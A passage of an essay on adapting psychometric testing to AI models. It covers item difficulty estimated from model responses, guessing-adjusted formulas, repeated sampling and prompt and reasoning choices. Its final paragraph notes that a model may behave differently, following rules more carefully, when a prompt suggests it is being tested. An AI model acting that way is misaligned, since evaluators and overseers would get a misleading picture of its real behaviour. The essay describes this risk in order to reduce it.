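A model won't go to university, but researchers can check whether its test scores predict how well it writes code, answers customers and summarizes documents, so the point about prediction is less damaging than it seems. Epoch AI did a small study of this type when it compared its index with its own office tasks. The SAT's record with students can't replace such studies, so each use of a model's score needs its own evidence.

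*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of tests that fail to carry over from people to models. (Psychometrics is the science of psychological measurement.) Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire changes people's answers little, but may change a model's substantially. Quick thinking is often a sign of high ability in people, but smaller language models are usually faster and less capable than larger ones.

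Wang and colleagues want to keep the methods of psychometrics but rebuild the tests. Researchers would first identify the abilities that explain models' behaviour, whether or not they resemble human ones, then write questions for those abilities and check that the scores are stable and predict something useful. Where people and models must take the same test, Wang and colleagues recommend differential item functioning, which compares people and models of equal overall ability on each question. If 80 per cent of the people and 40 per cent of the models get a question right, the question favours people.

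This check needs a fair way to identify candidates of equal ability. Testers usually match candidates by their scores on the other questions, which works if most of those questions measure the same ability in both groups. When a whole examination is hard for students and trivial for a model, there may be too few such questions to match them on.

Wang and colleagues are also too hopeful about how well abilities predict performance. They write that if a system excelled at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, testers could confidently predict its performance as a medical assistant without trying it on specific tasks. The failures on easy questions suggest otherwise, since a model can reason well about a case and still misread a label. AMIE's developers were therefore right to test it in trial consultations.

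### What re-estimating difficulty repairs

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, are more optimistic about applying psychometrics to models. Two of them work at ETS, so there is disagreement within ETS. They accept that people and models find different questions hard, and note, for example, that comparing 9.12 with 9.9 can confuse models. They propose estimating each question's difficulty from the responses of many models instead of from people's.

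They use the formula from Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive tests, with an allowance for guessing:

chance of a right answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

As before, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates candidates. The new term, c, is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly. Suppose a question asks which of two decimals is larger, so c is 0.5, and let a be 1. If the difficulty estimated from pupils' answers is −1, a candidate of average ability (0) should have an 87 per cent chance of answering correctly. If the difficulty estimated from models' answers is +1, the chance for an average model is 63 per cent. Testers who used the pupils' figure would consistently overestimate models' chances on this question.

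Zhuang and colleagues argue that the method works because models resemble one another. Most share the same basic design, learn to predict the next token, and train on overlapping text, much as people share a brain structure and ways of learning. They cite researchers who predicted models' benchmark results from those of other models on other tasks, accounting for more than 95 per cent of the variation. Another team estimated models' full MMLU scores from 100 selected questions.

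This lets testers put models that answered different questions on a common scale and, as Hofmann and colleagues did, avoid questions that are faulty, too hard or too easy.

However, re-estimation can't show what the scale measures. Suppose all current models correctly answer 80 of 100 reading questions by matching words in the question with words in the text, without following the argument. Their responses would make these 80 questions look easy, and the estimates would be precise and predict new models' scores well. A model that followed the argument would get no extra credit on these questions. The problem is harder to notice when all the models share the same shortcuts, because those shortcuts leave no unusual pattern in the data.

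The scale is also no longer tied to human standards. An ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models used to set the scale, so it can't be used to judge whether a model is good enough for a hospital. Zhuang and colleagues themselves ask whether GPT-4o's 85.7 per cent on MedQA, a medical question set, means it is ready to serve patients. Better estimates of question difficulty would make that score more precise, but someone would still have to compare it with results in a clinic. The researchers also concede that models may eventually need a separate discipline of "machine psychometrics".

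To build keystones for models, researchers would need to know models' typical mistakes, much as a teacher knows pupils' mistakes. A teacher who sees the answer 2/5 knows at once what the pupil did, because thousands of pupils have done it before. Researchers could collect models' recurring mistakes and write questions that catch them. They would have to revise the collection constantly, because a new training method can remove one mistake and introduce another within months, whereas pupils have made the same mistakes with fractions for generations.

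### A candidate that can start again

Models are in some ways easier to test than students. A test run doesn't change a model's weights, so testers can reset it and ask the same question a hundred times, or run many copies at once. They can then tell whether the model gets the question right every time or only half the time, which they can't tell from a student's single answer.

Testers who give a model the same problem several times must also decide what counts as success. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In four attempts, it will solve the problem at least once 97 per cent of the time, and all four times 13 per cent of the time. The 97 per cent figure matters to a programmer who can check each attempt automatically and keep one that works. The 60 per cent figure matters to a customer who gets a single answer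 and can't check it, and the 13 per cent figure matters to a company that needs four correct answers in a row.

It isn't even clear what counts as one candidate when a model takes the test. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model told to play different characters is one person or several, and whether it is still the same person after more training. They suggest looking at how much its answers vary. Small variations could count as one person's good and bad days, while large ones would be more like differences between people. They don't set a threshold between the two.

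The right wording for a prompt depends on the purpose of the test, as with ExpertLongBench's checklists. Ordinary prompts show what a typical user will get, while carefully chosen ones come closer to showing the most the model can do. Either way, the score reflects both the model and the prompt, so a fair comparison gives each model the same chance to do well.

Testers also have to decide how much reasoning a model may generate before it answers, as examiners do with time limits. Many models do better with more reasoning, but the gains vary by task. In Humanity's First Exam, more reasoning improved performance much less on visual perception than on text and symbols. Allowing more reasoning can therefore change a model's relative strengths as well as its average score.

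A model may also behave differently when the prompt suggests it is being tested, for instance by following rules more carefully than in ordinary use. Testers can reduce this risk by making tests resemble real requests and by comparing the results with the model's behavior after release.
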